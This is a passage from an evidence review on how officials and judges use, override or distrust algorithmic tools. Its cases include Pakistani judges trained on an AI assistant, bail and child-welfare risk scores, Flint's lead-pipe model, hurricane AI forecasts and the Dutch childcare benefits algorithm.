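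The result depends on the task. For tasks that do not seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, participants with higher AI literacy were more receptive to AI than those with lower literacy. A fraud score is closer to this kind of task, while a chatbot that writes a sympathetic letter to a bereaved claimant is closer to the kind that does seem to need human qualities. A course on AI might therefore make caseworkers more receptive to the score and less receptive to the chatbot.

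Tully and colleagues studied consumers and students, and measured their AI literacy without trying to change it. They did not test whether participants were more receptive to good systems than to bad ones. Their findings undermine the assumption that ignorance generally leads to refusal, but do not show who makes better choices.

### When literacy lowers trust or only redirects it

Other research also finds that trust does not simply rise with knowledge. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) describes a study of medical AI in which people with better general digital skills trust it more, while people who know more about AI itself trust it less because they are more aware of the risks. In a study that followed people in the United States, Spain and Chile, AI literacy affected trust in AI-generated news only through people's attitudes to AI.

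Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, cite a survey model by the accountancy firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. In that model, trust in AI has a coefficient of 0.62 with confidence in how companies and governments control AI, but only 0.11 with people's AI knowledge, training and confidence in using it. If officials are similar, a credible regulator may raise their trust more than a course on AI would. Lucau and colleagues add that in Denmark, an index of AI literacy had risen to 0.56 by late 2025, while an index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41.

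As with other surveys of trust, these results do not show whether the systems were trustworthy. A doctor who learns that medical AI can fail on patients unlike those in its training data may become warier of every system, including one tested on her own patients. She would know more about AI but be no better at choosing between systems.

Researchers also disagree about whose trust in AI is most accurate. Haritz and colleagues describe people with moderate AI literacy as the most accurate and say very heavy users may trust AI too much. In Horowitz and Kahn's account, people in the middle trust AI too much and those at the top are the most accurate. Both could be correct if the heavy users Haritz and colleagues describe have not learned how AI fails. An index that combines using AI with understanding it cannot resolve the disagreement.

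### Short lessons in machine learning

Haritz and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Chiang and Yin as evidence that lessons can improve judgement. After short lessons in machine learning, members of the public relied on models that performed well and were cautious when the output was uncertain or flawed. *Knowing About Knowing* gives a narrower account of Chiang's work on such lessons. After a brief session taught people that a model may perform worse on some data than on others, they relied on it less for data unlike its training data.

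This is useful knowledge for a caseworker. If the fraud score's developers trained it on claims from cities, she might learn to be careful when it flags a seasonal farm worker. But the lesson helps only if the supplier tells her which claims the developers used. The narrower result also concerns only over-reliance.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that making people think before they accept advice, for instance by delaying it ("cognitive forcing"), reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. It also reports that AI literacy lessons have worked only for people with certain characteristics. An agency that sent every caseworker on the same short course could therefore expect uneven results.

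### Teaching officials to judge evidence

A trial in Pakistan came closer to teaching assessment skill, although it did not involve AI. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) worked with about 200 new entrants to the country's elite civil service, whom they call deputy ministers. The entrants said which of two books they wanted, and a lottery then decided which one each received. One was *Mastering 'Metrics*, which introduces ways to use data to work out whether a policy caused a result. The other was a self-help book, used as a placebo.

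Both groups wrote two graded essays on their book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed how to apply it at work. The essays counted towards their training record, and the best won prizes. The training was far more demanding than a short online lesson.

Six months after the officials received the books, the researchers asked how much public money they would pay for different kinds of evidence. Those who had studied econometrics offered four times as much as the placebo group for a randomised trial, and half as much for data that showed only a correlation. Both groups valued a senior official's advice about equally. The training had changed which evidence officials wanted rather than making them keener on evidence in general. The trained officials also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's regular assessments of research methods and public policy.

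The officials then chose between two policies for schools in a small town, deworming children or building computer labs. The researchers nudged them towards the labs by suggesting that IT was the future. Next, they showed everyone a summary of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later, and asked them to choose again. Among the trained officials, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. Officials in the placebo group did not respond this way, and some changed their beliefs in the opposite direction.

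Only officials who had expected an effect smaller than 13% changed their choice. Those who had expected a larger one had no reason to, since the trial's result was less favourable than they had assumed. The trained officials were therefore doing more than going along with whatever the researchers showed them.

This is the strongest evidence here that teaching officials to judge evidence changes what they do with it. Both groups saw the same summary, so the training must explain why only one acted on it. However, Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether the trained officials would reject a badly run trial. After months of learning that randomised trials are the best evidence, some might have accepted any study described as randomised.

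The course would help the head of the benefits office with only part of her problem. If the supplier claimed that offices using its score recover more money than offices that don't, she would see that the difference might arise because better-run offices are more likely to buy scores. She would still need to learn how to read an "area under the curve" and a table of error rates.

### Training judges to use an AI assistant

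In a larger experiment, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave trial judges in Pakistan an AI assistant and varied what the judges learned about it. They built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with the country's judiciary. When a judge enters a question, JudgeGPT searches 128,292 court rulings and 943 laws, picks the ten most relevant passages and writes an answer with citations, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

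The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The course on JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks and covered the tool's "capacities and limitations", according to a summary on the OxTalks website. Before the trial, only about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with large language models.

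Judges who took the course on JudgeGPT used it four times as much as those who took the general course. Both groups had the same tool and the same permission to use it, so lack of access cannot explain the difference. This is some of the best experimental support for the view that missing knowledge keeps officials from using AI. Government staff who get a useful tool but only a general talk about technology may therefore seldom use it.

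The course also led the judges to ask the tool more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions. A judge can compare a summary with the original, but checking a legal answer may require as much research as writing one, and a language model is more likely to invent something in such an answer. The trained judges therefore used the tool more overall but less for work where its mistakes were harder to catch. Lee and See would call this functional specificity, which a general rise or fall in trust would not produce.

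Districts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality did not get worse by the researchers' measures. These figures come from comparing whole districts and combine the effects of the tool and the course, so they do not show how much the training added.

Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether the judges could tell a good assistant from a bad one. Someone else had already chosen the tool and arranged for the judiciary to endorse it. The judges may have used it more because they understood its limits, because the lectures showed them what to type, or because nine hours with an enthusiastic teacher made it seem worthwhile. Ash, one of the researchers who built JudgeGPT, taught the course. The judges had also volunteered for the study, so those most opposed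 to AI may have stayed away.

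## What official records show when staff override a working tool

The Pakistani judges had volunteered for a trial, but agencies that have adopted a tool also keep ordinary records of what it recommended, what officials decided and often what happened next. Researchers can use these records to check whether overrides led to better decisions than the tool would have made alone. The records may cover tens of thousands of real decisions, but they usually lack some of the outcomes needed for this comparison.

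### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court can find out whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases him. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision that researchers want to evaluate also determines which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 defendants and predicts that 40 of them would commit misconduct if released. A judge releases 50 of them anyway, and 10 of those commit misconduct. That is a rate of 20%, half the rate the tool predicted for all 100. Whether the lower rate means she was right to overrule the tool depends on what the 50 she detains would have done if released.

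| Misconduct among the 50 released (known) | Misconduct among the 50 detained, had she released them (unknown) | Rate for all 100 | The tool's prediction of 40% | The judge's choice of whom to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% | Correct | Much better than chance |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | Too high | No better than chance |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | Much too high | Worse than chance |

The court's records would look the same in all three cases. When a judge detains someone the tool would have released, the records don't show what that person would have done if released.

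The missing outcomes are a problem for judges as well as researchers. A judge may hear about the people she released who went on to offend, but she cannot find out which of the people she detained would have turned up to court. So she cannot learn from her own cases whether the tool predicts better than she does, however long she uses it.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with the defendant's risk scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. The tool recommended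 release far more often than detention, so the two kinds of override were about equally common, and the judges were not simply stricter or more lenient than the tool.

The method works because the court's rota assigns defendants almost randomly among judges on similar shifts, so those judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those they release is close to the rate for all defendants below that score. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers plot the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. They can then estimate what would have happened if the tool had decided alone.

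Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency doesn't count as lack of skill. For example, the tool recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, and they estimate that 13.8% of this group would have committed misconduct. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 16% would have done 2.2 percentage points worse than the tool.

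By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. About 69% (standard error: 14 percentage points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

The estimates even suggest that the judges tended to detain the safer defendants, as in the last row of the table. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, which implies a rate of only about 9% among the people they detained. The 9% is rough, because moving the 14.7% by one standard error could put it anywhere between 3% and 15%. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released but raised the number of people who committed misconduct from about 13 to 15 in every 100 defendants.

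The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. More and less skilled judges overrode it about equally often, so a court that tracked only how often its judges followed recommendations could not have told the two groups apart. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the judges were similar in reliance but differed in discrimination, meaning how well they chose which recommendations to reject.

Experience, sex, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict a judge's skill, but former police officers were less likely to be among the more skilled. More and less skilled judges gave similar weight to the facts the tool used, but differed in how they used facts that were available to them and that the tool left out. The less skilled judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helps much in predicting risk. The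 less skilled judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the more skilled judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more skilled reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

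The comparison between the groups is less clear-cut because estimates for individual judges were noisy. Given that noise, Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as skilled if there was more than a 10% chance that she matched or beat the tool. As a group, though, the judges classed as skilled had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the tool's.

Different goals probably do not explain the judges' poor results, because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and violent offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool.

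It is less clear whether the judges lacked the skill to assess the tool. They had all been trained in the scoring system, and each report listed the facts behind the scores. Their clearest weakness was in judging defendants. A judge might understand the tool perfectly and still give too much weight to a missing telephone number. She might also underestimate how well the tool predicts, but these two mistakes cannot be distinguished using the court's records.

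### Goals that the score leaves out

Sentencing judges have more to consider than bail judges do. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia judges received risk scores for people they were about to sentence. The judges changed their sentencing in response but also departed systematically from the recommendations. The scores led to no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. In simulations, judges who strictly followed the recommendations would have imprisoned fewer people but given young defendants longer sentences.

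Young people are more likely to reoffend, so their youth raises their risk scores. But courts have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. A researcher who graded these judges only on how well they predicted reoffending would count that leniency as a mistake. A forecast of the tool's benefits that assumed judges would follow it would also have been wrong, however accurate the scores were.

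Some differences in goals between staff and a tool are harder to defend. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk assessment tool, cites evidence that judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, bail judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The study also reports that Virginia's judges varied widely in how much they knew about risk assessment and in how closely they followed it. The two may be related, but this finding does not show that judges who knew less overrode the tool more.

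Some overrides depend on how a decision might affect the judge. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which Albright thinks may be because they made leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges' ability to assess the tool can hardly have changed with the election, so something else must have caused many of their usual overrides.

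### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a software fault that researchers could not ethically have created on purpose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter care or be the subject of another report. If the score for entering care was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault caused the tool to treat some facts in a family's records as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports.

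The tool clearly influenced the staff. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had it, but among reports whose correct score made investigation the default, the share rose from 58% to 71%. Even so, they followed wrong scores less readily than right ones, and they were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all reports for which the tool made investigation the default, and 57% of those for which it did so wrongly.

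The staff may not have suspected the tool at all, even though this looks like an ability to tell good advice from bad. They could still see each family's original records, which the fault did not affect, and they had experience making decisions from them without a score. Giving some weight to the score and some to the records would have produced the same pattern. So the staff could correct individual errors without being able to assess the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault itself if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score.

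The "correct" score was also only a prediction, but there is some evidence that staff were right to depart from the scores they saw. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. However, these figures cover only families who were investigated, and nobody knows how many of the families that staff left alone needed help.

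Workers may also override a score they trust, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out. A worker might accept that a family is at high risk but decide against an investigation because a colleague visited last week.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a large Colorado county that avoided much of the selective labels problem. Teams of about five social workers there decide together which families to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see a risk score only for randomly chosen families. The researchers tracked the 4,681 children in the trial through hospital records, which show injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family.

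The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Its "area under the curve" was 0.76, which means that a randomly chosen child who later entered care would have a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not about three times in four. The fraud score in the benefits office example has an area under the curve of 0.81, but the tasks are too different to tell from these numbers which tool is more useful.

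Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams had access to their families' scores. The evidence for a benefit is fairly good but not overwhelming. The fall in admissions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A combined index of harm narrowly met it, but Grimon and Mills had chosen only the index's parts in advance, not how to combine them.

The teams achieved this without investigating more high-scoring children. They investigated about 30% of reports overall, and the share hardly rose with the score, whether or not they could see it. An auditor who only counted how often they followed the score would have concluded that they ignored it, although they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. The teams improved by choosing better among children with similar scores. Among children with the highest score whom the teams decided not to investigate,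 later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above average when they could.

According to notes from the meetings, teams that saw the score talked more about who had custody, who else lived in the household and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills think the score may have helped by summarising a family's history, which left the teams more time to think about the new allegation, which the tool did not take into account.

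The social workers knew what the score predicted and what kinds of information it used. Their training gave examples of when to disregard it, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse involving a child with no previous record. They could therefore assess the tool in a practical way, because they knew where it would miss risks. This skill may be one reason the trial succeeded, but all the teams worked under the same arrangements, so the results cannot show how much it mattered.

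Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided whom to investigate. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, it would probably have done no better than the teams that could see its score, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the bail study, the tool alone would have beaten most of the judges. One possible reason for the contrast is that the social workers had a detailed account of the new allegation, while the bail judges generally decided from the same short report that contained the scores.

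### Inspectors and tax officials

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which a city department tried two ways of deciding which restaurants to inspect. One used each restaurant's average number of past violations, while the other used a machine-learning model that also drew on online reviews. Both predicted violations much better than the inspectors did. But the inspectors had wide discretion and often overrode the recommendations, so the department's decisions did not improve.

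They did so partly to serve the department's other aims. Yet an earlier draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), reports that the overrides did not improve decisions by those standards either. So an official may sincerely have a different goal and still fail to advance it. Lack of technical skill is an unlikely reason for rejecting the simpler list, since anyone can understand a ranking by past violations.

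In Senegal, by contrast, tax inspectors seem to have had good reason to prefer their own choices. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues report an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the tax audits planned for the year and an algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm looked for anomalies in firms' tax declarations and for conflicts with information from other sources. Inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits it chose than the ones they chose themselves. The algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Someone who saw only the record of neglected audits might have blamed the inspectors for resisting technology.

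Earlier reports on the experiment were more favorable to the algorithm. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Ferreira (2021), in *How To Target Enforcement*, found similar rates of evasion in both groups, although inspectors chose larger firms and so brought in more in fines. In a later summary, Brockmeyer says that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. The size of the inspectors' advantage therefore seems to depend on the analysis. Selective labels add to the uncertainty, because audits that were not carried out could not detect any evasion. Inspectors may also have searched harder for evasion in firms they had picked themselves.

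Another experiment in Senegal compared ways of valuing property for tax in the capital (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026). It used professional assessors' valuations as a benchmark, so it did not have to rely on outcomes that officials' own decisions had filtered. Algorithms valued properties more accurately than officials and spread the tax more fairly. Fixed rules alone also did better than methods that combined rules with officials' judgement. *Discretion versus algorithms* attributes the officials' poorer results to limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. But knowing what a house is worth is a different skill from judging whether a valuation model works.

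Discretion helped in one of the two Senegalese experiments and hurt in the other, perhaps because officials differed in how much useful knowledge they could add. An inspector who has dealt with a firm for years may know what it hides in its declarations, whereas an official valuing an unfamiliar house may have little information that isn't already in the model. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

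### What an override can reveal

If a benefits caseworker approves a claim that the fraud score has flagged, the log will show the same override whatever her reason. She may know that the claimant's employer has just gone bankrupt, or she may think that stopping a family's income before Christmas is worse than paying a false claim. She may also be wrong about the claimant, or wrongly believe that the score is useless.

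With complete outcomes for many claims, researchers could separate some of these reasons:

| Why officials override | What complete records would show |
|---|---|
| They have relevant private information | Their decisions beat the tool on its own measure |
| They have a goal that the tool ignores | Their decisions may do worse on the tool's measure but better on another, and they favour certain kinds of case |
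| They misjudge the cases | Their decisions do worse than the tool |
| They misjudge the tool | Their decisions do worse than the tool |

Even complete records would not show whether officials had misjudged the cases or the tool. Asking them to log their reasons would help only a little, because a caseworker who underestimates the score's reliability will probably write that her own judgment was better.

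Researchers would learn more from a change in the tool's quality, because caseworkers who could assess the fraud score should override it more often once it got worse. The Allegheny fault did make the scores worse, but staff could have responded as they did just by reading the families' records. Researchers would also need to test separately how well each official could assess the tool. Neither the bail study nor the two child welfare studies did this, so they cannot show how many of the bad overrides officials would have avoided if they had been better at assessing the tool.

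## Cases of tools rejected, adopted after testing, and rightly distrusted

Records of overrides seldom show what would have happened if officials had decided differently. Flint, Michigan, is an exception, because crews eventually dug up the water pipes at about 31,930 addresses. Anyone can now compare a model's predictions with the pipes the crews found. The city used the model, dropped it for a year and went back to it under pressure from a lawsuit.

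### How Flint's model ranked homes

Flint changed its water source in 2014 without treating the new water properly, and lead leached from the service lines that connect homes to the mains. The city had to replace every line made of lead or galvanized steel, but its records consisted of old maps and more than 100,000 index cards. In *ActiveRemediation* (2018), Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues compared these records with what crews had found. Of 1,489 homes listed as having copper lines, about a quarter had another material in at least part of the line.

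These university researchers built a model that estimated how likely each home was to have a hazardous line. It combined many decision trees trained on facts such as a home's age, value and location. A second statistical layer adjusted the estimates for each part of the city, relying on the citywide pattern where crews had dug little. Replacement crews were to start with the homes most likely to have a hazardous line. Meanwhile, inspection crews used water jets to expose pipes at a more representative set of addresses, for as little as $250 a home. The researchers fed every result back into the model.

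On 1,606 homes kept out of its training data, the model caught 97% of hazardous lines but flagged about 27% of safe ones. (The paper swaps the false-negative and false-positive rates in one place, but only this reading fits its other figures.) Its overall accuracy was 91.6%, but calling every home hazardous would have been right roughly 78% of the time, because that share of the test homes had hazardous lines.

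By the end of 2017, crews had checked 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of 70%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The head of the programme put the rate for the last few months of 2017 above 80%. These figures measure the whole programme, not just the model. The programme deliberately inspected some homes where lead was less certain, and Abernethy and colleagues concede that their model had less influence on which homes were chosen for replacement, because that was politically harder to influence. In their simulation, following the model strictly would have cut unnecessary replacement visits from 18.8% to 2% and the cost of each replaced line by about 11%.

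The researchers had also made one poor forecast. In late 2016 they estimated that Flint would need to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 lines, when most of the digging had been at homes where officials expected lead. Crews eventually found about 13,000 hazardous lines, although the programme left out many of the city's empty houses. The forecast gave officials who remembered it some reason to be careful with the next one.

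### Why the city dropped the model

The engineering firm AECOM took over the programme in 2018 with none of the previous team's staff. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, sent five emails to AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, and got no answer. Wong told Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic, whose article Route Fifty republished, that the firm had only a "heat map" of the city. Schwartz said his team had offered a probability for every address. On either account, AECOM seems never to have looked at those probabilities, so it did not reject them for being unconvincing or hard to understand.

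The mayor, Karen Weaver, had other reasons. She wanted crews to dig in every ward and at every house on the blocks they visited, because residents complained when crews did a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. Wong said the administration didn't want to explain to a councillor why there was no work in their district. In mid-2018 Weaver also stopped the water-jet inspections, after lead turned up in lines that had looked like copper. That was a sound reason to doubt the inspections, and to doubt the model a little too, since it had been trained on their results.

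It was residents who could not assess the model, and that did matter in one way. Wong expected them to refuse to "trust a computer model", and Hendler (2019), in *As governments adopt artificial intelligence, there's little oversight and lots of danger*, writes that many did not understand why it picked the homes it did. Officials had spent 18 months dismissing residents' complaints about the water, and Weaver later said that people distrusted the government more than the model. Residents could also have understood the ranking and still objected to being near the bottom of it.

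The city could have treated everyone equally and still used the model, by promising to dig everywhere and starting where lead was most likely. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020), a federal judge later ruled that the city could use the likelihood of finding lead to decide which homes came first, but not to avoid checking the rest. By then the city itself wanted to skip most of two newer neighbourhoods with 180 homes, saying its records showed no lead there. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of those homes, and three of the eight homes already dug there had needed replacements.

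### What the digging showed

By mid-December 2018, crews under AECOM had explored 10,531 properties and found hazardous lines at 1,567, a hit rate of 15%. The drop from 70% overstates the effect of abandoning the model, because crews had already dealt with many of the likeliest homes. A fairer benchmark is the share of the remaining homes that had hazardous lines. According to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026), crews found 12,980 hazardous lines in all. Subtracting the work done by the end of 2017 leaves about 6,750 among 23,100 addresses, or 29%. Picking at random from those addresses would therefore have found hazardous lines about twice as often as crews did in 2018. The estimate is rough because the programme's boundaries changed and crews may have visited some addresses twice.

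The 2018 programme was also an accidental test of the ranking. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, list the voting precincts where crews dug most and those where the model predicted the highest rates. Multiplying their rates by the number of digs gives these totals:

| Precincts | Digs in 2018 | Hazardous lines predicted | Hazardous lines found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five with the most digging | 1,565 | About 300 | About 130 |
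| The five with the highest predicted rates | 74 | About 63 | About 73 |

The model overestimated lead in the safer precincts and underestimated it in the worst ones, but it ranked them correctly. Schwartz also estimated in a court filing that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines, and later digging found about 5,200.

Webb and colleagues give a formula for what a low hit rate costs. Contractors earned $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace, so at a hit rate of r each replaced line costs

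5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

dollars. That is about $6,300 at 70% and $22,000 at 15%. The real cost in 2018 was lower, because crews used the cheaper water jets for part of the year.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group suing the city on residents' behalf, argued that the new approach left lead in the ground for longer. In 2019 the city agreed to work through a list of up to 5,200 addresses from the model before digging anywhere else, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. BlueConduit, the researchers' company, then reported in *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* that the hit rate had returned to 70%. The court's figures imply a rate of about 29% between the end of 2018 and October 2020, but they include homes low on the list, which the city still had to check.

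The city still missed its deadlines. A judge held it in contempt in March 2024, and the state then took over the remaining work, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. Crews inspected the last line on 31 July 2026. Because the city ended up digging nearly everywhere, the model could not have prevented many of the 18,950 digs that found copper, and could only have helped crews remove the lead pipes sooner.

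Flint is weak evidence that officials refuse tools because they cannot assess them. From January to August 2018, crews found lead in 156 of 163 digs in the Fifth Ward and at 46 of 1,220 homes in the Second. Anyone could see from these results where the lead was without understanding decision trees. The city kept digging in the wrong places because the mayor had decided to treat every ward alike. It changed course only when the plaintiffs forced it to, along with the state, which threatened to stop paying.

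### Lead-pipe models that nobody checks

A similar model elsewhere may deserve much less trust. US rules allow water companies to classify service lines with a model instead of digging them up. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (Sohail, 2026) compared such classifications across New York State with what the same companies found when they inspected other lines. In 75 of the 153 localities that had used a model for at least 100 addresses, the records listed the same pipe material for all those addresses.

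That can be correct where the housing is new. But in seven localities, the companies' crews had found lead in at least 1% of the lines they checked. The village of East Rochester recorded all 472 of its model-classified lines as lead-free, while its crews found lead in 9.69% of 557 excavations. At that rate, about 46 of the 472 would be lead. New York City also recorded 43,215 model-classified addresses as lead-free, and Sohail estimates that between 1,150 and 1,450 of them have lead on the public side.

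Sohail audited the filed records, not the models. The companies may have sent crews to every line the model was unsure of and recorded only the ones it cleared, and the records don't show whether they did. In the median locality, crews had checked about one line for every seven that a model classified, and 23 localities had checked none. Flint used its model to decide where to dig first, so each dig tested it, but New York's companies used theirs to avoid digging. A lead pipe that a model wrongly cleared may therefore stay in the ground undetected.

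### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, had worked correctly. In their report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues call this a case of bias against automation, because the crew reported a descending military aircraft when Aegis showed a climbing civilian one.

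The official inquiry supports only part of that reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the inquiry found the plane was climbing inside its normal air corridor, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had said in the first public account that it was diving outside the corridor. But the displays did not show whether the plane was civilian. According to Snopes, every console showed a Mode III signal, which both military and civilian aircraft send. Crew members remembered a Mode II signal, which is military, although no console had shown one.

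Some of the crew misreported the data, and the captain acted on what they told him. The crew did not see a climbing plane on the screen and decide that the screen was wrong. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) attributes much of the misreporting to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, which the crew had to read from changing numbers on smaller displays.

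There is little evidence that the crew distrusted Aegis. Kahn and colleagues note that Navy training favoured human judgement and taught that the equipment for identifying aircraft might fail, but the manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. According to the inquiry, the crew thought they were passing on what Aegis showed. Telling them to trust it more would not have helped, but a screen that made it obvious whether the plane was climbing might have.

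Training people to defer to a system is also risky. The US Army taught its Patriot missile crews to react quickly and trust the system, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in Iraq, killing three people.

### Hurricane forecasts scored against the storm

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used AI models since June 2025. Like a caseworker given a fraud score, they cannot follow how a neural network calculates a storm's future position, but they find out within days whether it was right. While a storm lasts, the center forecasts its position and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead, and later compares each forecast with what the storm did. An eight-day storm produces about 32 forecasts, and the center can score every model it consults on the same storm.

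Before the 2025 hurricane season, Google DeepMind reported that in its own tests, its model's five-day forecasts of storm positions were on average 140 km more accurate than those of a leading European system. The head of the benefits office has only a supplier's claim of this kind. DeepMind's model, however, was then tested publicly during the season. According to preliminary figures by Brian McNoldy, a researcher at the University of Miami, its average five-day error in the Atlantic was 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US government model.

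The results held up in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that up to 6 September DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It had predicted storms' strength about as well as they did. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts and that the center ranks it among its best tools.

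Forecasters can trust a model for one purpose and doubt it for another because the scores are separate for path and strength, and for each day ahead. They can also use a model before they fully trust it. As Hurricane Melissa strengthened in October 2025, a forecaster at the center wrote that about 40 of 50 runs of DeepMind's model showed the storm reaching Category 5, the highest category, but that he was not ready to forecast that yet. Melissa reached Category 5 before it struck Jamaica.

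The 30% gap suggests that even these forecasters may rely on the model too little, since they had its output and still did worse. But part of a season is a small sample, and forecasters sometimes have to issue the official forecast before a model's newest run arrives. They are also experts in what they are predicting and have compared rival models for decades, so their success does not show that feedback alone would be enough for an office without that expertise or experience.

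### Two systems that deserved distrust

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the model's risk factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. A family that could not document a small part of its costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. A 2020 parliamentary inquiry estimated that about 26,000 parents were harmed, although the model did not select all of them and the harshness came from how officials applied the law. The country's highest administrative court accepted that approach until October 2019, so for years families' appeals failed. The Dutch civil servants who were wary of an algorithm's advice in early 2021 could draw on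 this example.

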